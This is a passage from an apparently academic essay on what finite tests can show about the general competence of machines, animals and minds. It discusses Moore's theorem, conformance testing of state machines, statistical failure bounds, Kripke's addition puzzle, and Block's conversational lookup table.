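Even where a defeating condition certainly exists, a tester may never come across it, and it may not matter. Antikythera's *Other Minds* gives the example of DAVE-2, an experimental system that steered a car but did not control its speed. At a T-junction it would presumably have taken whichever way was straightest. If the junction and the system's internal model were both exactly symmetrical, nothing could have broken the tie, and the car would have gone straight ahead and off the road. The road tests were unlikely to reveal this, because human drivers made the turns themselves. The flaw also hardly matters, since real junctions are rarely so regular and a slight asymmetry in the model would break the tie. A tendency to misjudge ordinary junctions would be far more serious and much easier to find.

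A single failure can therefore reveal a limit, provided that the tester can rule out an accident such as a misunderstood question, but no run of successes can rule a limit out. For example, a system that fails in one situation in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing tests in a thousand situations chosen at random.

One failure cannot be enough to show that a system lacks general competence, because people fail somewhere too, and by that standard nobody would be generally competent. But "everyone has limits" is a poor excuse for a system that fails whenever a situation differs slightly from the usual one. A tester learns more by finding out how far conditions must change before the system fails, and how often it will meet such conditions in use. Asking whether the system is tropistic in Dennett's extended sense doesn't help with this, because on any open-ended task every system is, including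 physicists as well as wasps.

### Beckermann's light-seeking bug

A narrower sense of "tropistic" keeps the contrast. In *Why tropistic systems are not genuine intentional systems* (1988, reprinted in *Aufsätze*, 2012), Beckermann tries to explain why thermostats and single-celled animals do not really have wants and beliefs, although one can describe them as if they did. He does not discuss Dennett's argument about finite mechanisms. His example is an imaginary mechanical bug with a ring of 24 light-sensitive cells on its back. The bug turns left or right, towards the side where the cell with the greatest output is. In one version it stops turning when the front cell has the greatest output, so it seems to want to face the light.

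Beckermann tests this appearance by changing the circumstances. If someone holds the bug in the air, its wheels go on spinning until it runs out of energy. He also puts it on a disc that rotates anticlockwise as fast as the bug turns, with a light to its right. The bug turns right, the disc cancels the movement, and the light stays to its right. It could succeed if it stayed still until the disc had brought the light in front of it, and only then started to turn. It never does this, because it turns whenever light strikes a cell on one side, whether or not turning helps.

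In Beckermann's view, a system with a genuine want does what it does because doing so is likely to achieve its goal. He sketches a mechanism that would make this true. The system has an internal model of its surroundings and three possible movements. If the model shows that the goal has not been reached, the system predicts how the first movement would change its surroundings, and makes that movement if it would achieve the goal. Otherwise it tries the second movement in the model, then the third, and stays still if none would work.

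His criterion for belief is similar. A bug that follows a moving light might continue to follow it behind a screen by calculating where it must be. The bug will move differently for two hidden lights on different paths, even if it is in equal darkness both times. Its present surroundings cannot explain the difference, so something inside the bug must represent the hidden light. This criterion may be too easy to satisfy, because a bug whose motor kept turning for a few seconds after the light vanished would also follow some hidden lights for a short way.

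The disc and screen transfer tests would expose the simple bug's rigidity. But Beckermann admits in a footnote that passing such tests may not be conclusive. He thinks a foolproof choice mechanism is impossible, so systems with genuine wants will also make mistakes. An engineer could also give the simple bug a rotation sensor and a rule for discs, and it would then pass the disc test without choosing anything. Beckermann concludes that a choosing system differs from the bug in how it produces its behaviour. His choosing system is still a finite mechanism, so in Dennett's extended sense it is as tropistic as the bug.

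### Noticing one's own repetition

People who read about the wasp often feel that they would have noticed what was happening. Hofstadter, in *Sphex*, calls the opposite of sphexishness "antisphexishness" and suggests that consciousness is the highest degree of it. Whatever one thinks of that as a theory of consciousness, the ability to notice that one is repeating oneself is a competence that a tester can study separately. (Hofstadter also remarks that the experimenter, who moved the cricket forty times, may have been the one in a rut.)

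A crude monitor needs only a counter that makes the wasp try something else after, say, five identical trips. The wasps that eventually pulled their crickets straight in behaved as though they had such a counter, although they may simply have stopped responding to a familiar situation. Deciding what counts as repetition is difficult. Brockmann put the prey in a different place each time, so a counter that responded only to identical trips would have missed the loop. A counter that ignored such differences would interrupt useful work, because a wasp that stocks her burrow with four crickets has to repeat much the same routine four times. A good monitor must determine whether the repetition is still achieving anything, which is another open-ended question.

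The monitor can also get stuck, for instance by always responding to a loop with the same useless alternative. Adding a second monitor to watch the first raises the same problem, and in a finite system the series of monitors has to stop somewhere. A system also cannot escape the problem by watching all of itself at once. A passage from Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, included in the course handout *Lecture 6 Quotes*, describes an imagined program that monitors itself and has ideas about its own ideas, but cannot follow all its own processes in complete detail. When it makes a choice, it therefore cannot tell where the choice came from.

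Strander notes that in *Elbow Room* Dennett uses a theorem about computers, the unsolvability of the halting problem, to support the claim that no perfect self-watcher exists. The problem is to write a program that, given any program and an input for it, always determines correctly whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, it could easily be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the first program predicts, so a program that is always correct cannot exist.

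Unlike the story of the improved wasp, this proves that every finite program fails somewhere on one particular task. But the proof applies to programs with unlimited memory, and real machines have a fixed amount. A machine whose memory consists of n on-off switches has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for 2ⁿ steps without stopping or receiving new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same cycle of states forever. A larger machine could detect this by counting the steps. But a counter that goes up to 2ⁿ needs slightly more than n switches, so it would not fit in the memory of the machine being checked.

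These results rule out only a perfect monitor. A system that remembers its last few actions can easily detect many short loops, and may miss only long or disguised ones. Fabre's forty removals tested for the simplest kind of loop. To find out how much repetition an animal or a machine can notice, an experimenter would have to vary the details between rounds, then lengthen the cycle, and include some repetitive tasks in which persistence eventually succeeds.

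## What finite tests can prove about a machine with hidden workings

Dennett's argument is about what a finite mechanism can do, and it leaves open how much a tester can learn about one without looking inside. Computer scientists study this question with a sealed machine that has a few possible inputs. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, which the tester cannot see. After each input, the machine produces an output and enters its next state, which may be the same one. The input and the current state completely determine the output and the next state.

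Vaandrager and Melse (2024) use a turnstile as an example in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. The turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. A coin produces no visible response but unlocks the bar. The next push lets one person through and locks the bar again.

### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can establish how a machine with hidden workings will respond to every input sequence. For any machine and any finite set of input sequences, there are other machines that would give the same outputs for those sequences but respond differently to some other sequence.

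Vaandrager and Melse give a short argument that finite tests alone cannot prove how a machine with hidden workings will always behave. Suppose the longest trial contained N inputs. Someone could build a larger machine that counts its inputs, behaves like the original through the Nth, and behaves differently after that. For example, a turnstile that works properly for a thousand inputs and then locks permanently needs only about 2,000 states. A tester who restarts it before each trial and never gives it more than a thousand inputs per trial cannot tell it from a sound one.

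Moore's theorem implies that a tester cannot prove from trials alone that a machine is perfect, not that the machine has a fault. A turnstile may well be perfect, contrary to Dennett's claim that every finite mechanism will misfire somewhere.

### The combination lock

A fault can also be present from the start and still be very hard to find. A keypad that beeps whenever someone presses one of its ten digits needs only one state. A faulty keypad could behave the same way until someone enters a secret six-digit code, after which every key buzzes instead. It only has to track how many digits of the code the latest presses match, from zero to six, which takes seven states. So six extra states are enough to hide the fault behind one of a million possible codes.

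A machine with k extra states can hide a code of k digits, and the tester may have to try all 10ᵏ possibilities. Yannakakis (2006) states the more general result that a lock with n states and d inputs has dⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations. The tester can save presses by overlapping the codes, since pressing 1234567 enters both 123456 and 234567. With the best ordering, the tester can enter every six-digit code in 1,000,005 presses instead of six million. But each extra digit still makes the search about ten times longer.

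The search is hard because the keypad makes the same sound for five correct digits followed by a wrong one as it does for six wrong ones. An engineer who knows that a bridge can carry ten tonnes can assume that it will carry five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this reasoning does not work for software. Programs fail on specific combinations of events that are not obvious in advance, rather than because some identifiable stress has become too great.

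### When the number of states has a limit

The turnstile that counts to a thousand can mislead the tester only because it has so many states. If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, a finite test can prove that the machine will always behave correctly. For a turnstile with at most two states, three short tests are enough if the tester restarts the machine before each one.

| Inputs | Correct responses |
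|---|---|
| Push, push | Locked, locked |
| Coin, coin, push | Nothing, nothing, opens |
| Coin, push, push | Nothing, opens, locked |

Suppose a sealed machine gives all these responses. Call its starting state A and its state after one coin B. The bar is locked in A and opens in B, so A and B are different states, and the machine has no others. A push in A must leave the machine in A, because the bar is still locked on a second push. A second coin must leave it in B, because the next push opens the bar. A push in B must return it to A, because the bar is locked on the push after that. After eight inputs, the tester knows what each input does in each state and can work out the response to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

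Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a general recipe, known as the W-method. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, explain, the tester needs one set of input sequences that reaches every state of the correct machine, and another set that can tell any two of those states apart. Each test begins with a sequence from the set that reaches the states, continues with a string of up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and ends with a sequence from the set that tells them apart. The tester uses every possible string in the middle. If the machine passes and has at most k more states than it should, its outputs are correct for every possible sequence. (Kocsis and colleagues extend the method to some machines that are not deterministic.)

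For the turnstile, this recipe gives 3 × 2ᵏ tests, after the tester drops any test that is just the beginning of another. That makes 3 tests if there are no extra states, 3,072 if there may be ten, and over three million if there may be twenty. In general, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows with the square of the number of states the machine should have, but exponentially with the number of extra states. No cleverer recipe can avoid the exponential growth because, as the combination lock shows, the tester has to try every code that the extra states could hide.

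A low limit on the number of states is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional on-off variable inside a machine can double its number of states. Five extra variables could therefore give the two-state turnstile 64 states. To allow for the 62 extra states, a tester would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take more than 400 years at a billion tests a second. Nobody testing a wasp or a horse could put a useful limit on its number of states.

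Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the machine, faulty or not, can be reached in at most k inputs from some situation on a list the tester has chosen. They proved that the W-method and some related methods already cover all such machines, including very large ones. For example, one model of part of an operating system's networking software has 55 states and 13 inputs. If k is 2, the tests for this model cover machines with up to 9,309 states.

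Some methods that use fewer inputs do not give this wider guarantee. One of them produces five tests for the turnstile, which detect every faulty machine with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse describe a five-state machine that passes all five but fails on the sequence coin, push, coin, push, which is two people paying and walking through in turn. For the same three-state limit, the W-method produces six tests, including this sequence. They use 22 inputs in total, two more than the other method's five tests.

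The assumption seems reasonable for accidental faults, which often lie close to ordinary use, but less so if someone may have hidden the fault on purpose. To include the keypad with the six-digit code, the tester would have to set k to at least 6, and would again have to try a million codes.

If the inputs are limited in length, a lookup table, which stores a ready-made output for every possible input, could pass a complete set of tests. Philosophers have imagined one that could hold a conversation.

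### What a clean run of random trials shows

A tester who cannot limit the number of states can make an assumption about the cases instead. Suppose that the machine fails on a fraction p of the cases it will meet in use, and that the tester draws n cases independently from the same source. The probability that the machine succeeds on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which this probability is only 5%, set

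(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Under the rule, a surgeon who had done 50 operations without complications could still have a complication rate of up to 6%.

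The 95% is not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. To calculate that probability, statisticians must first decide how probable each failure rate was before the trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that they should use all their earlier knowledge to do this, because the standard ways of expressing ignorance can give conflicting results. After 300 clean trials, treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 95% upper limit of about 1%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.64%.

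Very low failure rates take far too long to establish in this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To bring the 95% limit down to that level, engineers would have to run a system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. For one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated the average time to the next failure as 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and 1,054 units after 130. Total testing time had grown almost twelvefold between those two points, for less than a fourfold improvement. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of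 running. Engineers who improved Dennett's wasp one subroutine at a time would presumably face the same diminishing returns, along with the risk that a repair introduces a new fault.

The 3/n rule also holds only if the tester draws cases in the way that future cases will arise. If the horse Hans had answered 300 sums in a row correctly for questioners who knew the answers and stood where he could see them, the rule would have put his failure rate below 1%, but only for questioners like these. Another 3,000 such trials would have lowered the limit without revealing that he nearly always failed with questioners who didn't know the answers. Similarly, the keypad fails for one random code in a million, but it fails every time for someone who knows the code. A failure rate therefore applies only to a particular source of cases. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be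 much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested three small language models on nine school arithmetic problems, using about 100,000 versions of each with different names and numbers. One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of one model's failures on it came when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one answer, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A person whose problems often involved 2/7 would see far more failures than the average rate suggests.

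Such clustering can also help a tester. Kim and colleagues used the failures they had already found to identify risky values, tested those values more often, and gave each of these results less weight to keep the estimated failure rate correct. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. The method cannot start until the tester has found some failures, so it would be useless on the keypad, where the first failure reveals the whole secret.

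### Checking a law instead of the answers

With the 3/n rule, the tester has to know the right answer in every trial. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test that does not require this, as long as the answers ought to obey a certain law. In the simplest version, a function f takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns a single 0 or 1. To add two strings, one adds them position by position, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The function is linear if

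f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all strings x and y. For example, f might return 1 when exactly one of the first and third positions contains a 1, and 0 otherwise. Then f(1100) = 1 and f(0110) = 1. The two strings add up to 1010, and f(1010) = 0, which is indeed 1 + 1.

The tester repeatedly picks x and y at random and checks the equation. If only a small fraction of all pairs would fail the check, then f agrees on almost all inputs with a function g that satisfies the equation for every pair.

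The proof constructs g out of f. For any string x, each string r gives an estimate of what the value at x ought to be, namely f(x + r) + f(r). The estimates from two random strings r and s agree whenever f(x + r) + f(s) and f(x + s) + f(r) both equal f(x + r + s). Each of these equations is a random check of the usual kind, so they both hold with probability at least 1 − 2ε. It follows that at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of all strings r give the same estimate for x. Let g(x) be this majority estimate. For any x and y, each of the following equations then holds for all but a fraction 2ε of the strings r:

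- g(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)
- g(y) = f(x + y + r) + f(x + r)
- g(x + y) = f(x + y + r) + f(r)

If ε is less than 1/6, at least one r satisfies all three equations. Adding the top two cancels f(x + r), because 1 + 1 = 0, and leaves g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), so g is exactly linear. Wherever f differs from g, most choices of r produce a failed check, so f can differ from g on at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2ε) of inputs.

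By the 3/n rule, 300 clean checks put ε below 1%, again with 95% confidence, so f agrees with a linear function on about 99% of its inputs. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the strings, so 300 are enough even for strings of 100 digits, which have more than 10³⁰ possible values.

The test would almost certainly miss a single wrong value at one secret string, just as it would miss the keypad's code. But the user can still find the correct value at x by picking a random r and adding f(x + r) and f(r), since f is probably right at both strings. Repeating this with several values of r and taking the majority answer makes the result more reliable. If the program is right at most inputs, he can use it this way to get the correct value at any input with high probability.

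This assumes that f always gives the same answer to the same string, whatever the tester asked before. A machine with a memory, such as the keypad, might not. Passing also shows only that f is close to *some* linear function, and a program that always returns 0 passes. To identify that function, the tester must also determine the function's value at each string that contains a single 1. A greater limitation is that few competences obey such a simple law. Nobody has found a comparable equation for feeding larvae or taking part in a conversation.

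### Kripke's puzzle about addition

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke described a version of the problem in which looking inside does not seem to help. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should have been 5, because the person has always used "plus" to mean another operation, quaddition. Quadding x and y gives x + y if both are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Every previous sum the person has done fits both operations.

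Moore's tester wants to know what a machine will do next, while Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes it true that a person meant addition all along. The sceptic claims that even someone who knew everything about the person's past behaviour and state of mind could not find such a fact. Saying that the person was following the school method of adding in columns does not answer the sceptic, because the person has applied the word "carry" in only finitely many cases too, and the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way.

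Some philosophers reply that what a person means depends on his dispositions, so he meant addition if he would have answered 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so people have no disposition to add them. People also make systematic mistakes. If a man regularly forgets to carry, the dispositional view seems to imply that he is correctly calculating something other than addition. Kripke adds that the view describes only how a person would answer and doesn't explain how he ought to answer, given what he meant.

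Defenders of the view can answer the point about long numbers by asking what the person would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory. Scientists often idealize in this way. The objection from mistakes is harder to answer, because it is difficult to describe conditions that exclude every mistake without already assuming that addition is the standard.

The dispositional view at least addresses the right question for someone testing a machine, who wants to know whether it would answer 125, whatever that answer may mean. But it gives no method for finding out. A machine that quadds behaves like one that adds until it is given a number of 57 or more, so a tester who had tried only smaller numbers would be in the position Moore described.

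Another reply is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke answers that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. That answer does not apply to the tester, because there is certainly a fact about what the machine would output. But the tester still has a problem, because simplicity seems to depend on vocabulary. In a language with a basic word for quaddition, addition would need a special clause for numbers of 57 and above.

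With a machine, though, one can count parts. An adding machine that adds column by column using a 200-entry table would need extra parts to compare each number with 57. A limit on the number of states is a numerical simplicity assumption of this kind. But evolution and language model training don't have to produce the simplest mechanism that fits the cases so far. The model that had trouble with 2/7, for example, had an exception that no programmer would have written into it.

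A finite set of tests can prove that a competence is general only if we also assume something about the machine or the source of the cases, and each assumption needs different evidence. An engineer who knows a machine's design may be able to justify a limit on the number of its states, but someone testing an animal usually cannot. A tester can draw cases at random but cannot ensure that future cases will come from the same source. Examiners often also rely on an assumption about the people taking the test. For example, a keystone set is a minimal set of questions that nobody in a given population answers correctly without understanding the concept, so a perfect score is evidence of understanding only for members of that population.

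## A machine that converses by looking up its answers

A lookup table could hold a conversation if it stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. The philosopher Ned Block described such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that a machine could converse well without having any intelligence. He was arguing against the idea, much older than computers, that conversation can distinguish a mind from a machine.

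### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how to tell a real person from a machine built to look and act like one. One of his two tests was conversation. He could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cried out in pain if you touched it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that rearranged its words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. His other test was variety of action. He thought a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it had not been acting from understanding.

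Descartes gave one reason for both tests. He called reason "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. He thought no machine could have enough parts for everything that happens in a life. Wheeler points out in *Plastic Machines* that Descartes elsewhere allows machines some simple learning and memory, so he did not regard every machine as a lookup table. Descartes thought of a machine as a collection of devices that each work only within a narrow task.

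Descartes wrote that it was "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough devices. *Descartes' influence on Turing* (Abramson, 2011) explains this phrase using another of his books, in which he calls something morally certain if it is certain enough for ordinary life. For example, people who have never been to Rome are morally certain that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so could have been lying. So Descartes seems to have considered success in conversation very strong evidence of reason, but not logical proof of it.

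### Turing's test and his reply about storage

The mathematician Alan Turing probably knew this argument. Abramson examined Turing's copy of a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and found a pencil line beside a summary of Descartes's tests. Turing had pressed hard enough to dent five pages. In 1950 he published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed the Turing test.

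In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to decide which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, and the machine tries to mislead him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought success was sufficient for attributing thought to a machine but not necessary, because a machine might think very differently from people and be bad at impersonating them.

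Turing also replied to people who listed things they said no machine would ever do. One item was to have "as much diversity of behaviour as a man", which is close to Descartes's complaint. Turing answered that this was just a way of saying that machines could not have much storage capacity. He added that, until recently, few machines could store even a thousand digits.

Wheeler thinks this reply is too quick. People have a large stock of responses, but they also keep what they do relevant as their situation changes. A dinner guest who says "It's cold" may want the window shut or may mean the soup. A machine with an enormous store of facts and rules would have to find the few that matter at that moment. Engineers could add rules for judging relevance, but the machine would then have to find the relevant ones among those, and so on. Researchers call this the frame problem. Extra storage makes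 it worse because the machine has more to search.

Wheeler's criticism works against a machine that stores general rules and has to choose among them, but not against a table of whole conversations. Each entry in such a table belongs to one exact context, and the machine finds it by matching the words typed so far. So with unlimited storage, Turing's reply would be correct, although he would probably have disliked anyone taking it literally. Abramson quotes Turing's 1951 remark that it would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine", for a machine's teachers to arrange its experiences so that it grew into a form they had already planned. In Abramson's reading, Turing believed that a thinking machine must be unpredictable even to someone who knows its program, and expected that any machine able to pass his test would meet this condition.

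### Block's machine

Block begins by improving the definition of intelligence that he wants to refute. He removes the human judge, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist mainly by looking for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so it answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict, and reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd. Block therefore requires only that the replies be sensible, and grants for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

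He then changes the definition from performance to capacity, because a paralysed person cannot reply and a person who wants to seem stupid will not reply sensibly, though both could if their circumstances or wishes were different. Conversational intelligence is now the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. This covers every question the tester might have asked as well as the ones he did ask, so it is hard to see how a purely behavioural definition could be more demanding.

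The machine that satisfies it looks up its replies in a store of recorded conversations. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers, with as much time and money as they need, picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker is sensible, and records these strings on tape. To keep the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour.

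A more compact version stores a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening, one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on. The machine follows whichever branch matches what the interrogator types.

Both versions have the capacity that the definition requires, yet Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand, as a reply to exactly that conversation. The definition is therefore wrong. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view Block calls psychologism.

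Block accepts that intelligent beings may think differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles. It would be absurd to call them unintelligent for that reason. Psychologism has to exclude only one kind of process, and Block thinks everyone will agree to exclude it. He compares the machine to a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Jones shows no skill of his own, like the arcade chickens that pecked when a light flashed.

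Block admits that he cannot say what kind of processing intelligence requires, but he doesn't need to, just as one can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better definition. He also says that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without any clever programmers, because its processing would be equally simple.

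Transfer tests ordinarily expose a rigid repertoire, but Block's table has a reply to every change that anyone could type within the hour, so no transfer test that fits into the hour would expose it. The table is an extreme case of what Moore's theorem allows, because it has no replies for anything typed after the hour ends.

One response is to keep the length of the test secret. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic can answer that this limit is irrelevant, because with more time and memory people could continue using the abilities they already have, just as an adding machine with more memory could handle longer numbers by the same method, whereas the table would need new entries. Block accepts this, but points out that the critic is now comparing the mechanisms that produce behaviour, as psychologism recommends,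 and not the behaviour itself.

### The size of the table

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, works out the size of a table for conversations only 100 words long, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each word in the conversation can be any of the 10,000, so the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

A 100-word reply takes about 1,300 bits (0s or 1s) to store, so the whole table would need about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

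The programmers could store far less in the tree version, where only the interrogator's words create new branches. If he contributes half of the 100 words, the tree has 10²⁰⁰ endings instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. Block suggests using Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, which would reduce the number to 850⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁶. Covering about half a minute of talk would still take 10⁶⁶ endings for every atom in the observable universe.

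An hour is far worse. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even after restricting the judge mostly to common words, he counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. Fifty turns would therefore give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. (McDermott's own total is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is too small by a factor of 10⁸⁵⁰, but it makes no difference to his argument.)

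McDermott gives an example of where this waste comes from. Suppose a judge types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program would store the name in one place and retrieve it when he asked. The table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and so on, and each branch has to repeat the rest of the conversation. The programmers must also store delays, because a judge would notice if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 and 702.

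Choi bases a definition of intelligence on this difference. A system memorises if its description has to get longer for the system to give more answers, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length can produce correct answers over an unlimited range. In this sense, a program for long multiplication knows how to multiply and a list of products does not, even if they agree on every product in the list.

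A table can nevertheless be part of a general competence, as the 200-entry table for column addition is, because the method reuses the same entries. Block's machine never uses an entry twice in one conversation. The machine is rigid because each entry serves only one conversation, not because it looks things up.

Choi's definition is stricter than most people would want. It implies that an electronic circuit that adds numbers of up to, say, 64 binary digits does not know addition, because longer numbers would require a larger circuit. A tester who can see only behaviour also cannot use the definition to work out how long a machine's description is.

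### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Dennett raised the question of size when he responded to a version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. Artificial intelligence researchers were used to tasks in which each additional step multiplies the work by ten or more, and some of them held that intelligence consists largely in preventing this explosion. Dennett proposed adding this to the definition, so that a system would be intelligent if it could reply sensibly to anything and avoided the explosion in doing so. Block's table would not be intelligent under this definition.

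Block replies that this concedes his main point, since the new condition is about the process inside the machine. He also thinks that "averted" is ambiguous. If it means only that the explosion comes after the test ends, a cleverly reduced table might satisfy the condition in a short test. If it means that the explosion never comes, people might not satisfy it, because human thinking may also depend on methods that would become unmanageable on a long enough task. The worry about people is reasonable, but the one about short tests is not very convincing, because half a minute of Basic English is already too much for a complete table.

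Block's other complaint is that the condition is ad hoc, so new counterexamples would require new conditions. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and works out from this what your fingers would type. It would solve the same equations over and over, so it would avoid a combinatorial explosion, but Block argued that it would not be thinking. This example is much weaker than the table. If the computer follows every particle, it also follows everything your brain does with the question, and it is far from obvious that none of this counts as thinking. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that Block later agreed he had gone too far in a similar claim about a machine that simulates a person's psychology.

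Block responds to the objection that the table is physically impossible by saying that he needs it only to be logically possible. A definition has to be right about every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. He adds that the table may be physically possible after all. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber replies that according to current physics a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides. This rules out the scenario with electron-sized creatures but doesn't answer Block's point about definitions.

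Block is right that physical limits cannot rescue a behavioural definition of intelligence, but a tester does not need a definition. McDermott cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing had to claim only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his game think. Similarly, fingerprints are good evidence of who opened a safe, even though two people could conceivably have identical ones and nobody would define a person by them. If no lookup table in the actual universe could pass the test, a tester can disregard that explanation when a machine passes.

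### Shieber's calculation

Shieber tries to show how a short conversation rules out a table. His model is the interactive proof, a method in computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random questions, with a small, known chance of error. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures. Victoria secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the dots rearranged, and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty right answers, Victoria can be almost sure that the structures differ, although she has seen no proof in the ordinary sense.

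To apply this to conversation, Shieber assumes that the tester draws his conversations at random from all the possible ones. He counts a machine as having a general capacity if it replies sensibly in more than half of them. He does not require perfection, because people sometimes reply foolishly too. Now suppose that the machine does well in at least 75% of k test conversations. If it really lacked the capacity, it would fail in at least half of all possible conversations, and the tester should expect at least k/2 failures. He has seen no more than k/4. The probability of so few failures is at most

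e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

A table that occupies S bits can hold at most S replies. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts n characters long. Once 2ⁿ is much larger than S, the table can cover only a tiny fraction of these texts and will almost certainly fail the test.

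To find the largest possible S, Shieber supposes that someone could store one bit in every cube of space with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the smallest scale at which physicists think storage could make sense. This gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He takes the part of the universe that could affect us to be at most 15 billion light years across, which makes about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The total is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and he raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A table of that size runs out when 2ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰, so

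n = log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664 characters.

The result hardly depends on the physics, because multiplying the storage by a huge factor adds only a little to the length.

| Storage available to the table | Length at which it runs out | Time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹²⁰ bits, a limit from more recent physics | About 400 characters | 24 seconds |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits, Shieber's cautious estimate | About 660 characters | 40 seconds |
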